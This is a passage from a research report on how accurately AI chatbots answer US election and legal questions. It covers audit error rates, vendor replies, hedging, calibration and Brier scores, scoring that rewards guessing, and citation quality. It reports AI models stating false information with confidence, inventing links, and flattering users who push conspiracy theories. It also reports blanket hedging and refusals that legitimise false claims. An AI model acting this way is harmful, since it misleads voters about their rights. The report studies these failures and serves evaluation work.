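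Changing facts can't easily explain some of the other errors. ChatGPT listed a 2026 Senate race in Missouri, and Alexa listed one for Chuck Schumer's seat in New York, although Senate seats follow a fixed six-year cycle. Claude named two people as Wyoming's candidates for the US Senate who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. A Maryland guide from Google's AI Mode, by contrast, was out of date. It showed Representative Steny Hoyer facing a challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January.

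### What the companies replied

Anthropic made the most specific objection. Its spokesperson told NPR that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them similar.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since Anthropic's published instructions to Claude do not apply to the API. De la Fuente and colleagues list the same limitation for five of their six models. But it probably does not fully explain Claude's poor results. Schaul and Duncan appear to have used the consumer versions, since they describe the links that ChatGPT and Claude add below their answers. Claude was still one of the two chatbots most often wrong. IFPG could help settle this by publishing its comparison.

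OpenAI told NPR that "the experiment described" was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. This seems to refer to NPR's own test, in which a reporter pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. The statement does not address the finding that one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was wrong or outdated. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot handles election questions. Meta pointed to more than $30 billion in safety and security spending over ten years, but that figure does not show how accurate its chatbot's answers are. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not reply.

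The *Post* got more concrete results. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and ChatGPT's behaviour appeared to change after the reporters contacted the company. Google said AI Mode automatically checks its claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned their partnerships with Democracy Works. Those partnerships did not prevent the errors Schaul and Duncan found, perhaps because a service built around registration and deadlines does little to help identify who is on a particular ballot.

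These quick repairs help users, but they make audits hard to replicate. A researcher who repeated the *Post*'s test in November would have been testing different products.

### Why the rates run from 0% to 90%

| Audit | When | Subject | Main rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) with a factual error |
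| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | The same plus mail voting, polling places, candidates and counting, mainly three states | 0% with a factual error |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | News questions about elections | 36% with a factual error; 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states, English answers | 12% outdated or inaccurate; 29% not both accurate and complete |
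| *Washington Post* | Published October 2026 | House district for an address, every county | 11% wrong; 48% no district |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics in 63 close races | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% able to mislead a voter |

The choice of questions is probably the largest cause of the spread in results. States United and the Institute both tested answers about Pennsylvania, only a few months apart. States United found no errors, while the Institute found outdated or inaccurate information in 16% of answers. States United mostly asked how, when and where to vote. Many of the Institute's questions were about what happens when something goes wrong, such as a signature that doesn't match or a missed deadline for changing an address. Those rules have more conditions, and legislatures and courts change them more often.

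The results still depend heavily on which states are tested. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were being contested in court, and they warn against treating the results as a national average. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. IFPG's 63 races were all competitive, so they probably got more news coverage than most, which may have made its questions about candidates easier than usual.

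Differences between countries could be larger still. Anchor Change describes a test by Demos, a British think tank, in which AI services gave misinformation on 34% of questions about three Scottish constituencies. Some said voters needed identification at polling stations, which is true for UK Parliament elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections. This is much like giving a Nevada voter another state's registration deadline.

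Asking each question only once adds noise, because a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The Institute found the same model giving right and wrong answers on the same issue in different responses. Most of this noise averages out over 150 questions, but not for a single question in a single state. The finding that DeepSeek answered the Spanish mail-voting question properly only for Colorado and Michigan rests on ten individual responses, so it could easily be different on another day.

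The month of a test can raise or lower the measured rate. In January, candidates were still entering Arizona's race for governor. In June, data from the Democracy Works partnerships may not yet have had its full effect. By October, candidate lists had settled, but courts had had several more months to change the rules. Only States United repeated its test, and it changed the questions and the states. The table therefore doesn't show that assistants were flawless in February and got steadily worse.

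### One set of answers, seven headlines

The definition of failure can matter as much as everything else combined. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about voting (the numbers here are invented):

- 55 are correct and complete.
- 20 are correct but leave out something the voter needs.
- 14 contain a wrong or outdated fact, and 6 of those could cost the voter their vote.
- 11 decline to answer.

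Suppose also that 45 of the 55 complete answers rely on sources the graders consider weak, and that 25 of the 100 questions are only about the date of the election, which the assistant gets right every time.

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts, election-date questions only | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Errors that could cost a vote | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Any wrong or outdated fact | 14 of 100 | 14% |
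| Any wrong or outdated fact, leaving out refusals | 14 of 89 | 16% |
| Wrong or incomplete | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| Wrong, incomplete or no answer | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Wrong, incomplete, no answer or weak source | 90 of 100 | 90% |

All these rates accurately describe the same assistant, but some are easy to improve without helping anyone. If the assistant refused every question, its rate of wrong facts would fall from 14% to 0%. If it only cited better sources for the 45 complete answers, the last rate would drop from 90% to 45%, but voters would still read the same instructions.

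The most important figures for a voter deciding whether to trust an assistant are the 6% and the 11% of questions that got no answer, while a developer trying to fix the assistant needs the whole breakdown. Of the published audits, IFPG's comes closest to meeting voters' needs because it separates errors that could mislead them from errors in general.

### Constitutional questions

None of these rates measures how well assistants handle questions about third terms, the death of a president-elect or the line of succession. States United's list has no questions on these topics. The Institute's ordinary questions were about the time, place and manner of voting, and IFPG's were about candidates and voting rules. Forum AI covered a wide enough range that some of its questions may have been constitutional, but its published rates do not separate them. IFPG also planned prompts about legal disputes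 after the election, which would be closer to these topics but would concern results rather than who may hold office.

The existing grading schemes would need changes to work for contested questions. The Institute's second grade covers answers that are "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete". That makes sense for ballot deadlines, which have definite answers. But an assistant could be marked down for correctly reporting that lawyers disagree about whether a twice-elected president can become vice president. The Institute's rule against stating "a conditional outcome as automatic" would suit contested questions better, since it already counts one form of false certainty as an error.

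Assistants might do better on constitutional questions than on voting rules, because the Constitution's text rarely changes and lawyers have written about it at length. Or they might do worse, because official election sites, which help a lot with deadlines, have little information about what happens if a president-elect dies in December. The closest thing to evidence is Opper's poll of six models on a third term, which is far too small to give an error rate.

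## When should an assistant hedge, and how can hedging be measured?

An assistant should hedge when the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, when lawyers disagree, when the rule may change before the user acts, or when the assistant can't confirm the current rule. The reply should give the specific reason rather than a general warning that election law is complicated, because the user's next step depends on it. If the answer varies by state, the user can say which state they mean. If a court is about to rule, the user can check again nearer the election.

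### Useful hedges, blanket hedges and false certainty

The AI Democracy Projects workshop in early 2024 produced examples of all three. When testers asked where to vote in a Los Angeles zip code, GPT-4 replied that polling places change and that the county would have current information. This hedge is useful because it identifies what is uncertain and tells the voter where to find the answer. For a Phoenix zip code, Gemini produced a long list of outdated polling places, many of them outside the area. This was false certainty, since polling places change between elections.

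Blanket hedging casts doubt on the whole answer without identifying anything uncertain. For example, testers asked Claude whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, where the law bans insignia relating to a candidate, measure or party on the ballot. Claude declined to give a definitive answer and implied that poll workers would decide. A panel unanimously judged this reply biased, according to Proof News.

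Blanket hedging is most harmful on settled questions that the public disputes. Asked "Is there voter fraud in Georgia?", Claude replied that it had no definitive evidence either way and that "reasonable people can disagree in good faith". The panel called this extremely harmful because it "legitimizes election denial". Some qualification would have been reasonable, since the question was vague and any large state has occasional cases of fraud. A good reply would have distinguished those cases from the 2020 result.

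Refusing to answer is the extreme form of blanket hedging, and assistants now do it much less. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited how ten leading chatbots handled false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals fell from 31% to zero, while replies containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Decoder.

The drop in refusals explains only about half of the rise in false information. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the time and gave false information in 18% of all cases, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had started answering everything with the same accuracy, the overall rate would have risen to 26%, not 35%. Either the questions they used to refuse were harder, or their answers got worse. The Decoder suggests their answers may have got worse because the chatbots had begun searching a web that contains a lot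 of planted disinformation.

### False certainty on conditional rules

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 test of voting questions, de la Fuente and colleagues found that models frequently gave definite answers to questions whose answers were conditional, had recently changed or depended on procedural detail, without warning users that the answer might vary. They call this a recurring pattern but do not report a separate rate for it, so it is unclear how many of the errors it caused.

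One of the questions models answered worst came from an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline to change their address and asked whether they could still vote. Seven of the twelve answers were inaccurate or outdated. Models often named the wrong polling place for such a voter, and they overstated what happens to a provisional ballot cast at the wrong location. They also repeatedly suggested that anyone may return someone else's ballot, though some states restrict this and violating those limits can be a crime.

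The Utah results suggest that assistants sometimes state a rule with false certainty even when they can describe its exception. When the researchers asked directly about a mail ballot without the four-digit identification number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned that officials could check the signature instead. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

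The models could evidently find the exception, so a test that asks only about the missing number would not detect the problem. An audit should also include broader questions that involve the same rule. The omission matters most to someone who has already posted the ballot, because a voter who forgot the number may wrongly assume the ballot won't count. Being told to fill in the number does no harm before the ballot is posted.

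### Do assistants hedge on false claims?

The same researchers also tested for the opposite fault, hedging on false claims. They asked all six models five leading questions about each of the ten states, such as whether voting machines can flip votes or how many noncitizens vote without getting caught. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones.

Muse Spark gave ambiguous replies to 22% of the English prompts and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%. No other model exceeded 4%. These two models produced about 20 of the roughly 23 English replies that neither refuted nor affirmed the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate is a large change from the 2024 reply about Georgia, although the questions were different.

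Under the grading rules, a reply counted as a refutation only if it clearly rejected the claim. A heavily qualified correction counted as ambiguous, as did "experts disagree" on a settled matter. This is a sensible way to detect false balance, but it works less well when a claim is partly true. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. One prompt on that subject began by stating, correctly, that illegal harvesting took place in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018. The state ordered a new election because of it. A reply to that prompt should accept the fact and reject the conclusion that mail voting is generally corrupt, but a grader could easily mistake such a reply for an ambiguous one.

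The rule for numbers is also debatable. When asked how many noncitizens vote undetected in Ohio, GPT-5.5 estimated "roughly 0–20 in a typical major Ohio election" and added that the number was not in the hundreds or thousands. The grading guide classes this as affirming the claim because nobody can count undetected votes. The reply was falsely precise, but it described the problem as tiny, so classing it with replies that endorse claims of fraud seems harsh. Only four English replies in the whole test counted as affirmations, so reclassifying one would noticeably change the total.

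A language model graded the replies, and analysts checked a 5% sample of about 30. They judged the grades to be 92% to 100% accurate. The test also stopped after one question, whereas a real user who believes a claim would probably argue, so De la Fuente and colleagues call their results an encouraging best case.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how chatbots respond when the user does argue. It published the test in August, and Lawrence Norden, a co-author, describes it in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, borrowed material from X, where users had been asking Grok about such theories, and repeatedly questioned the chatbots' replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory, including claims about rigged machines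 and fake ballots appearing after the polls close.

Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to agree with people who push them. They praised the testers' patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions, but still presented the facts. He thinks this manner persuades suspicious people better than a blunt correction. However, about half of the replies contained an error or a bad citation.

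Both tests used familiar claims that fact-checkers had already covered extensively. Norden agrees that new claims are a concern but notes that they usually repeat old themes, such as untrustworthy mail ballots. That helps only partly, because an assistant can know that claims of widespread mail fraud are false without knowing what happened last night in one county, and the North Carolina case shows that such an allegation is occasionally true. When asked about a new allegation in a particular place, the assistant should report what officials have confirmed, say that the rest is unverified, and explain how rare proven cases are. It should not flatly deny the allegation, because that would also express more certainty than the evidence supports.

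### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The same standard applies to an assistant's answers, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration should be one of the main criteria for judging language models.

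*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists expected calibration error and the Brier score among the usual measures. To find the calibration error, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

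Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about registration deadlines. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where 0 means confidence matches accuracy in both groups.

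The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = Σ (confidence − outcome)² ÷ N

The Brier score is the average squared gap between an assistant's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose an assistant gives three answers with 90% confidence, two right and one wrong, and a fourth with 60% confidence, which is right. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.16, and their average is about 0.25. The one confident mistake cancels the benefit of the three correct answers, because an assistant that claimed 50% confidence in every answer would get about the same score.

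Testers should report both calibration error and Brier score, because calibration error alone can reward blanket hedging. Two assistants might each be right 75% of the time. The first claims 75% confidence in every answer, so its calibration error is zero, but users cannot tell which answers to check. The second claims 95% confidence in all its right answers and 20% in all its wrong ones. Most people would much rather use the second, even though its calibration error is worse, at about 0.09. Its Brier score is better, at 0.01 against the first assistant's 0.19.

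*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest. If the same holds for election law, assistants will hedge too much on easy questions, such as the date of the election, and too little on hard ones, such as the deadline for fixing a signature. The study was not about election questions, so this is a guess.

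Assistants also rarely attach a percentage to an answer. A tester can ask for one, which may change the reply, or translate words such as "probably" into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) examines whether models can convey uncertainty through hedging words as people do. Testers who translate these words into numbers should first check how ordinary readers understand them, because one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

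### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want high scores, so they end up with models that guess.

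Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that answers with 60% confidence can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so it should answer. At 75% confidence, both options have an expected score of 0.

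*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, tests the idea on 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced right answers from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%. Most users would welcome that trade, but the model would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

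The researchers then told the models how many points a wrong answer would lose. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The other three models were Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four have since been superseded, so current models may judge the risk better.

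The threshold should probably be high for voting questions, because someone given a wrong deadline can lose their vote, while checking with an election office takes a few minutes. A threshold of 0.95 would deduct 19 points for a wrong answer. The threshold could be lower for a question asked out of curiosity, such as who was third in the line of succession in 1890.

Answers to contested legal questions do not fit neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these three categories are incomplete and that some errors depend on context missing from the question, as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. A voter who doesn't name a state creates the same problem. The best reply may be to ask which state, but ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking.

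An assistant that says "no court has decided this, and lawyers disagree" is describing the state of the law, not saying "I don't know." It can be 95% confident that a question is unsettled, and if it is right, it should get full credit. A grader who treats every expression of doubt as an abstention would give it none.

### A test for legal hedging

A test for legal hedging has to check whether an assistant expresses doubt about unsettled claims but not settled ones. In a hypothetical example, lawyers write 100 claims about election and succession law, 70 settled and 30 unsettled, and testers ask two assistants about each one.

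| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged on unsettled claims | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hedged on settled claims | 7 of 70 (10%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |
| Total hedges | 31 | 31 |
| Difference between the two rates | 70 points | −1 point |

Assistants A and B hedge equally often, so counting hedges would not distinguish them. A hedges mostly where the law is unsettled, while B hedges on about three claims in ten whether or not the law is settled, so B's hedges don't help a user identify the unsettled claims. B also states 21 unsettled claims as if they were settled, compared with six for A.

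The results should report the two rates separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide poor hedging. A treats 87 of the 100 claims correctly, and B treats 57 correctly. An assistant that never hedged would score 70, because 70 of the claims are settled, and would beat B despite being wrong about every open question. The difference between the two rates avoids this flaw because it is zero for an assistant that always hedges and for one that never does.

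Lawyers should classify the claims as settled or contested before anyone sees the replies. Graders should judge each claim separately, since one reply can contain both kinds. For example, an answer to whether Trump can serve a third term should be firm that he can't be elected again but uncertain about whether he could become president by succession. A hedge should count only if it applies to the claim being graded and gives a correct reason. Otherwise an assistant could pass by ending every reply with "consult a lawyer". Claims about conditional rules need a third group, in which the assistant passes by naming the condition or asking for the missing fact.

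One hundred claims are enough to distinguish A from B but not to rank similar assistants. With only 30 unsettled claims, A's 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Asking each question several times, in different words, would also show whether the hedges are consistent.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a similar test on American case law. When judges cite an earlier case, they often summarise its holding, the legal point it decided. In the test, this summary is hidden and the model has to choose the right holding from five. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "none". Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

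Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was available. The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose wrongly in 38% of the altered items but gave a needless "none" less than 8% of the time. Jev answered "none" about 44 percentage points more often when the right holding was missing than when it was available, and Gemini did so at least 54 points more often. So Gemini was better at telling the two kinds of item apart, and Jev made fewer wrong choices partly because it abstained more often in general.

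Which of the two is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Demir knows of no estimate of this for legal research and tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. The language models in the test also used low reasoning settings and could only pick an option, so an assistant that can search and explain its doubts might do better.

### Confidence when the law has changed

A study from India suggests that an assistant's confidence is least reliable where a legislature has recently changed the law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three assistants 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, a supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 in 19 scenarios (31.7%), Perplexity in nine (15%) and ChatGPT in four (6.7%).

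ChatGPT correctly answered every question on the basic rules of making a contract, and Perplexity and Meta AI each got at least 80% right. On ten questions about a remedy that India's parliament changed in 2018 and about related newer law, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer statute. Old guides may similarly explain the errors about Minnesota's witness rule, but ten questions are too few to prove much about either country.

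The study also included an unsettled question. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the 2018 change did not apply to existing contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues argue that a reliable assistant should point out the uncertainty. But they told each assistant to act as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, so a low confidence score was almost the only way to express doubt. They acknowledge that this pressure may have raised the scores. A better test would let the assistant reply that the question is open.

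### Scoring answers when no court has ruled

Because unsettled questions can't be graded against a simple yes or no, a grader can compare the assistant's hedging with how much experts disagree, or wait for a court to rule and score the assistant's forecast. These two scores measure different things, and neither shows whether the assistant stated current law accurately, so the grader needs to record all three separately.

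| Part of the reply | What to score it against |
|---|---|
| What the law is today | The text and court orders in force on that date |
| Whether lawyers disagree, and how much | A panel of specialists |
| What a court will probably decide | The eventual ruling, using the Brier score |

For the second entry, suppose 13 of 20 constitutional lawyers say that a twice-elected president cannot become vice president, and seven say that one can (again, invented numbers). A reply that most specialists think the route is closed, but a substantial minority disagrees, would match the panel. "Experts agree that it is closed" would overstate the agreement. Fine distinctions are pointless with so few people, because the true share saying no could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 85%. The organisers should also decide in advance how much agreement makes a question settled, perhaps 90%.

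The results depend heavily on who is on the panel. In the spring of 2025, two fact-checking sites asked different experts about this question and got noticeably different answers. Publishing the panellists' names and reasons would let readers judge whether the panel's split reflects the profession's. Each panellist should also say both what the law means and how a court would rule, since a lawyer can believe one reading is correct and expect judges to adopt the other.

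Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against a court's eventual ruling. Before the Supreme Court decided *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, the case about late-arriving mail ballots, an assistant could have given Mississippi a 60% or a 90% chance of winning. Mississippi won, so the Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.01, where lower is better. But the justices split five to four, which suggests that 60% may have been the more sensible estimate. A tester would need dozens of rulings to tell good judgement from luck. Many questions about presidential succession may never reach a court, so for those the panel is the only available standard.

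Mixing a forecast with a statement of current law can mislead voters even when both are sound. On 1 November 2026, an assistant could have been nearly certain that Pennsylvania counties had to count an undated but otherwise valid mail ballot, and quite unsure whether the Supreme Court would keep that rule for later elections. If it had replied that the ballot "may or may not count", a voter might have thought their vote wouldn't count. It should have said that the ballot counts in this election, then mentioned the pending case in a separate sentence.

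## What should an answer cite, and when should it send the user to an election office?

The assistant should cite the law itself or the controlling court ruling when someone asks what the law is, and the voter's own election office when a voter asks what to do. It should also send the user to that office for information the assistant lacks, such as where the user votes or whether officials have accepted their ballot.

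### Three tests of a citation

A good citation leads to a page that exists, supports the claim next to it, and states the rule in force. A citation that meets only one or two of these conditions can still mislead a voter.

| Claim and citation | Does the page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it the rule in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You vote at the library", with a link to a county page that the model invented | No | – | – |
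| "Pennsylvania no longer asks voters to date the envelope", citing the Third Circuit's 2025 ruling | Yes | No, the ruling only stops counties from rejecting undated ballots | – |
| "Arizona voters have five business days after the November 2026 election to fix a signature", citing the state's permanent statute | Yes | Yes | No, a temporary law sets five calendar days |
| "Arizona voters have five calendar days", citing that temporary law, HB 2785 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

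A program can check most links, but some dead links were once real, so the tester should look for the address in a web archive before concluding that the model invented it. Someone has to read both the claim and the page to check whether the page supports the claim. Checking that the rule is still in force takes the most work, because the tester has to look for later laws and court orders that the cited page may not mention.

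Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations (the numbers are invented), of which 95 lead to real pages. Of those pages, 76 support the claim, and 68 of these also give the rule in force. An audit that only checked for broken links would report a 95% success rate, although only 68% of the citations are safe to rely on. Testers should also count claims that have no citation, or an assistant could score well by citing only the claims that are easy to source.

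### Which source suits which claim

For claims about what the law is, the usual order of preference for sources is the text of the law, court rulings, official guidance, scholarship and then news, though this order varies with the claim.

The text of the law is the best source when an answer depends on exact words, as with "elected" in the Twenty-Second Amendment. The citation should point to the specific section, because a link to an entire legal code is little help to an ordinary reader.

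A ruling takes priority over the text of a law once a court has interpreted, blocked or struck down that text, as with Pennsylvania's undated ballots. The assistant should cite the opinion to show what the court decided and the docket to show whether the decision still stands. It should not present a passing remark, such as the 1977 comment about Richard Nixon and the presidency, as a decision.

Official guidance is usually the best source for practical steps, such as which form to use, where to send it and when it is due. It should come from the office that runs the user's election. Alaska's election office is a good source on Alaska's deadlines, but its summary of *Watson* misstated Mississippi's deadline.

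Scholarship is the right source for showing that lawyers disagree and why. An answer about the vice-presidential route to a third term should cite at least one scholar on each side, since a single article can make an unsettled question look settled. Even an excellent article is a poor source for a filing deadline.

News is the lowest-priority source for legal rules, but it is often the only source in the first hours after a ruling or a candidate's withdrawal. The assistant should replace the news citation with the court order or official notice as soon as either is available. Citing the original document also protects against copying errors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles rather than the originals.

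Many answers need two citations. A Pennsylvania voter who forgot to date a ballot needs the Third Circuit's ruling to know that the ballot should count, and the state's tracking page to check whether the county has received it.

### What assistants cite

On ordinary voting questions, assistants mostly cite respectable sources. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 test, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 5,806 of 9,757 citations (60%) were to government sites and about 25% were to civic nonprofits. No model tended to cite partisan sources.

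The mix of sources did not predict accuracy, however. Of the two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 2,648, only 38% of them to government sites. Muse Spark's answers were wrong about as often when they cited social media as when they did not. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, but any effect is probably weak, because the type of site shows who published a page, not whether the page is current or supports the claim. For example, Arizona's permanent statute is on an official site but gives the wrong 2026 deadline for fixing a signature.

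Having no citation at all was a much worse sign, since only a third of those answers were complete.

What assistants cite also depends on the question. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about false claims of fraud, 40% of the citations were to news organisations. Muse Spark took 20% of its citations from social media, nearly all from Facebook and Instagram, which its developer owns. Innovating for the Public Good's study of close races asked mainly about candidates. Gardner reports that local and regional news made up 17% of the 1.57 million citations in the answers, and national news 10.8%. When the researchers repeated attacks on Democratic candidates in their questions, local news rose to 31%, while reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%. Partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. Gardner attributes the shift to the questions because it did not depend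 on which assistant answered.

Chatbots cited worse sources when asked about foreign policy. In Forum AI's test, 35% of answers on that subject cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Good sourcing on voter registration is therefore weak evidence of good sourcing on other subjects.

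Reliance on Wikipedia is the main weakness in answers about who is running. States United counted 3,481 links in its 2026 round; 41.5% went to state and local government and 12.3% to Wikipedia. ChatGPT averaged five to seven Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor, secretary of state or attorney general. Under nearly every condition tested, none of the answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site. An assistant can use Wikipedia to find names, but only the official filing list can confirm that someone is a candidate. Checking that list might also have prevented many of the omissions that States United found.

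### How often citations fail

The Brennan Center's August 2026 test has the most useful figures on bad citations in election answers. Half of all replies had a factual error or a citation problem. According to Hendrix's interview, one in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations.

If those fractions are close to exact, about one reply in six had both problems, one in six had only a factual error, and one in six had only a bad citation. A reader who trusted every reply with good citations would have missed about half of the replies with factual errors. All of these replies were to conspiracy theories, so the rates may differ for questions about deadlines or succession.

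In early 2024, the Las Vegas Sun reported that Gemini gave testers links to nonexistent websites and references to imaginary polling places. Search has probably made such inventions less common, since the model can copy the address of a page it has just found, but it does not ensure that the page supports the answer. States United cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of answers from Google's AI search summaries, depending on the model, were not backed by their sources. The questions were general, not about elections.

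In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study by Magesh and colleagues, tested AI tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although they retrieved real legal documents. The products have since changed, so those rates are out of date, but the definition is still useful because it counts citing a real case for the wrong point as a failure.

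In Demir's 2026 test, newer models still often matched a real case to a plausible but incorrect statement of what it decided. A user who only checks that the case exists would not notice the mistake. The models could not search, so the test does not measure how often they miscite cases in everyday use.

Most users probably check even less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports experts' concern that people may not take the time to check the claims behind a confident answer. An assistant should therefore put the citation next to the claim it supports and name the source in the sentence, so readers can quickly see whether a deadline comes from a state office or a news story.

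### When official pages disappear or can't be trusted

Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to pages from the Justice Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that used to help states secure their elections. Norden, the report's co-author, told Hendrix that many were broken because the Trump administration had taken the pages down. In those cases, the models cited pages that had once existed, which is a different fault from inventing them.

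An agency does not repeal a law or disprove a fact by removing a web page about it. If the page explained a statute, the assistant can cite the statute. If the page reported an investigation, the assistant can cite the underlying report or a court ruling that relied on it. If the page was the only source, the assistant can cite an archived copy, provided it gives the copy's date and mentions that the agency removed the original. The assistant should also check whether the agency replaced the page with a correction, since agencies sometimes take pages down because of errors.

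Norden also raised the harder case of a formerly trusted agency publishing false information about elections. He did not know what chatbots would do then, and thought AI companies should be planning for it. A simple preference for government websites would fail in that case. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted citations by domain type, so a false page on a federal site would count towards the 60% of citations that went to government sources.

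An assistant should choose its source by asking which body has authority over the fact in question. States run American elections, so a state's election office is a better source than a federal agency for that state's deadlines and vote counts. Norden notes that nearly every jurisdiction outside Louisiana now has a paper record of each vote, and that officials audit those records to check the machines. An assistant can cite the audits when a federal official claims that machines changed the result. It can still cite a federal agency's page, but only as evidence of what the agency claims.

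State and county officials can also be wrong about the law. Once Pennsylvania's supreme court overruled Bucks County's 2024 vote to count ballots with date problems, an assistant had to follow the court, even if a county web page still listed the earlier vote. Likewise, an official copy of President Trump's 2025 executive order on elections was good evidence of what he had ordered, but not of which parts were in force.

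When the conflict is unresolved, the answer should name both bodies, say which one currently controls what the voter must do, and recommend the safer course if there is one, such as dating the envelope in Pennsylvania.

Neglected web pages are probably a more common problem than disputes between officials. De la Fuente and colleagues ask election offices to look for outdated PDFs and pages from previous elections that are still online. This takes staff time. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report research calling for more resources for election offices and better coordination with AI companies. An office that finds a recurring mistake in an assistant's answers needs a contact at the company to report it to.

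### Answering, referring, listing links or declining

An assistant has four basic ways to respond to an election question.

| Response | Advantage | Main drawback | Best used when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Quick and complete in itself | The user may not notice an error | The answer is settled and needs no local information |
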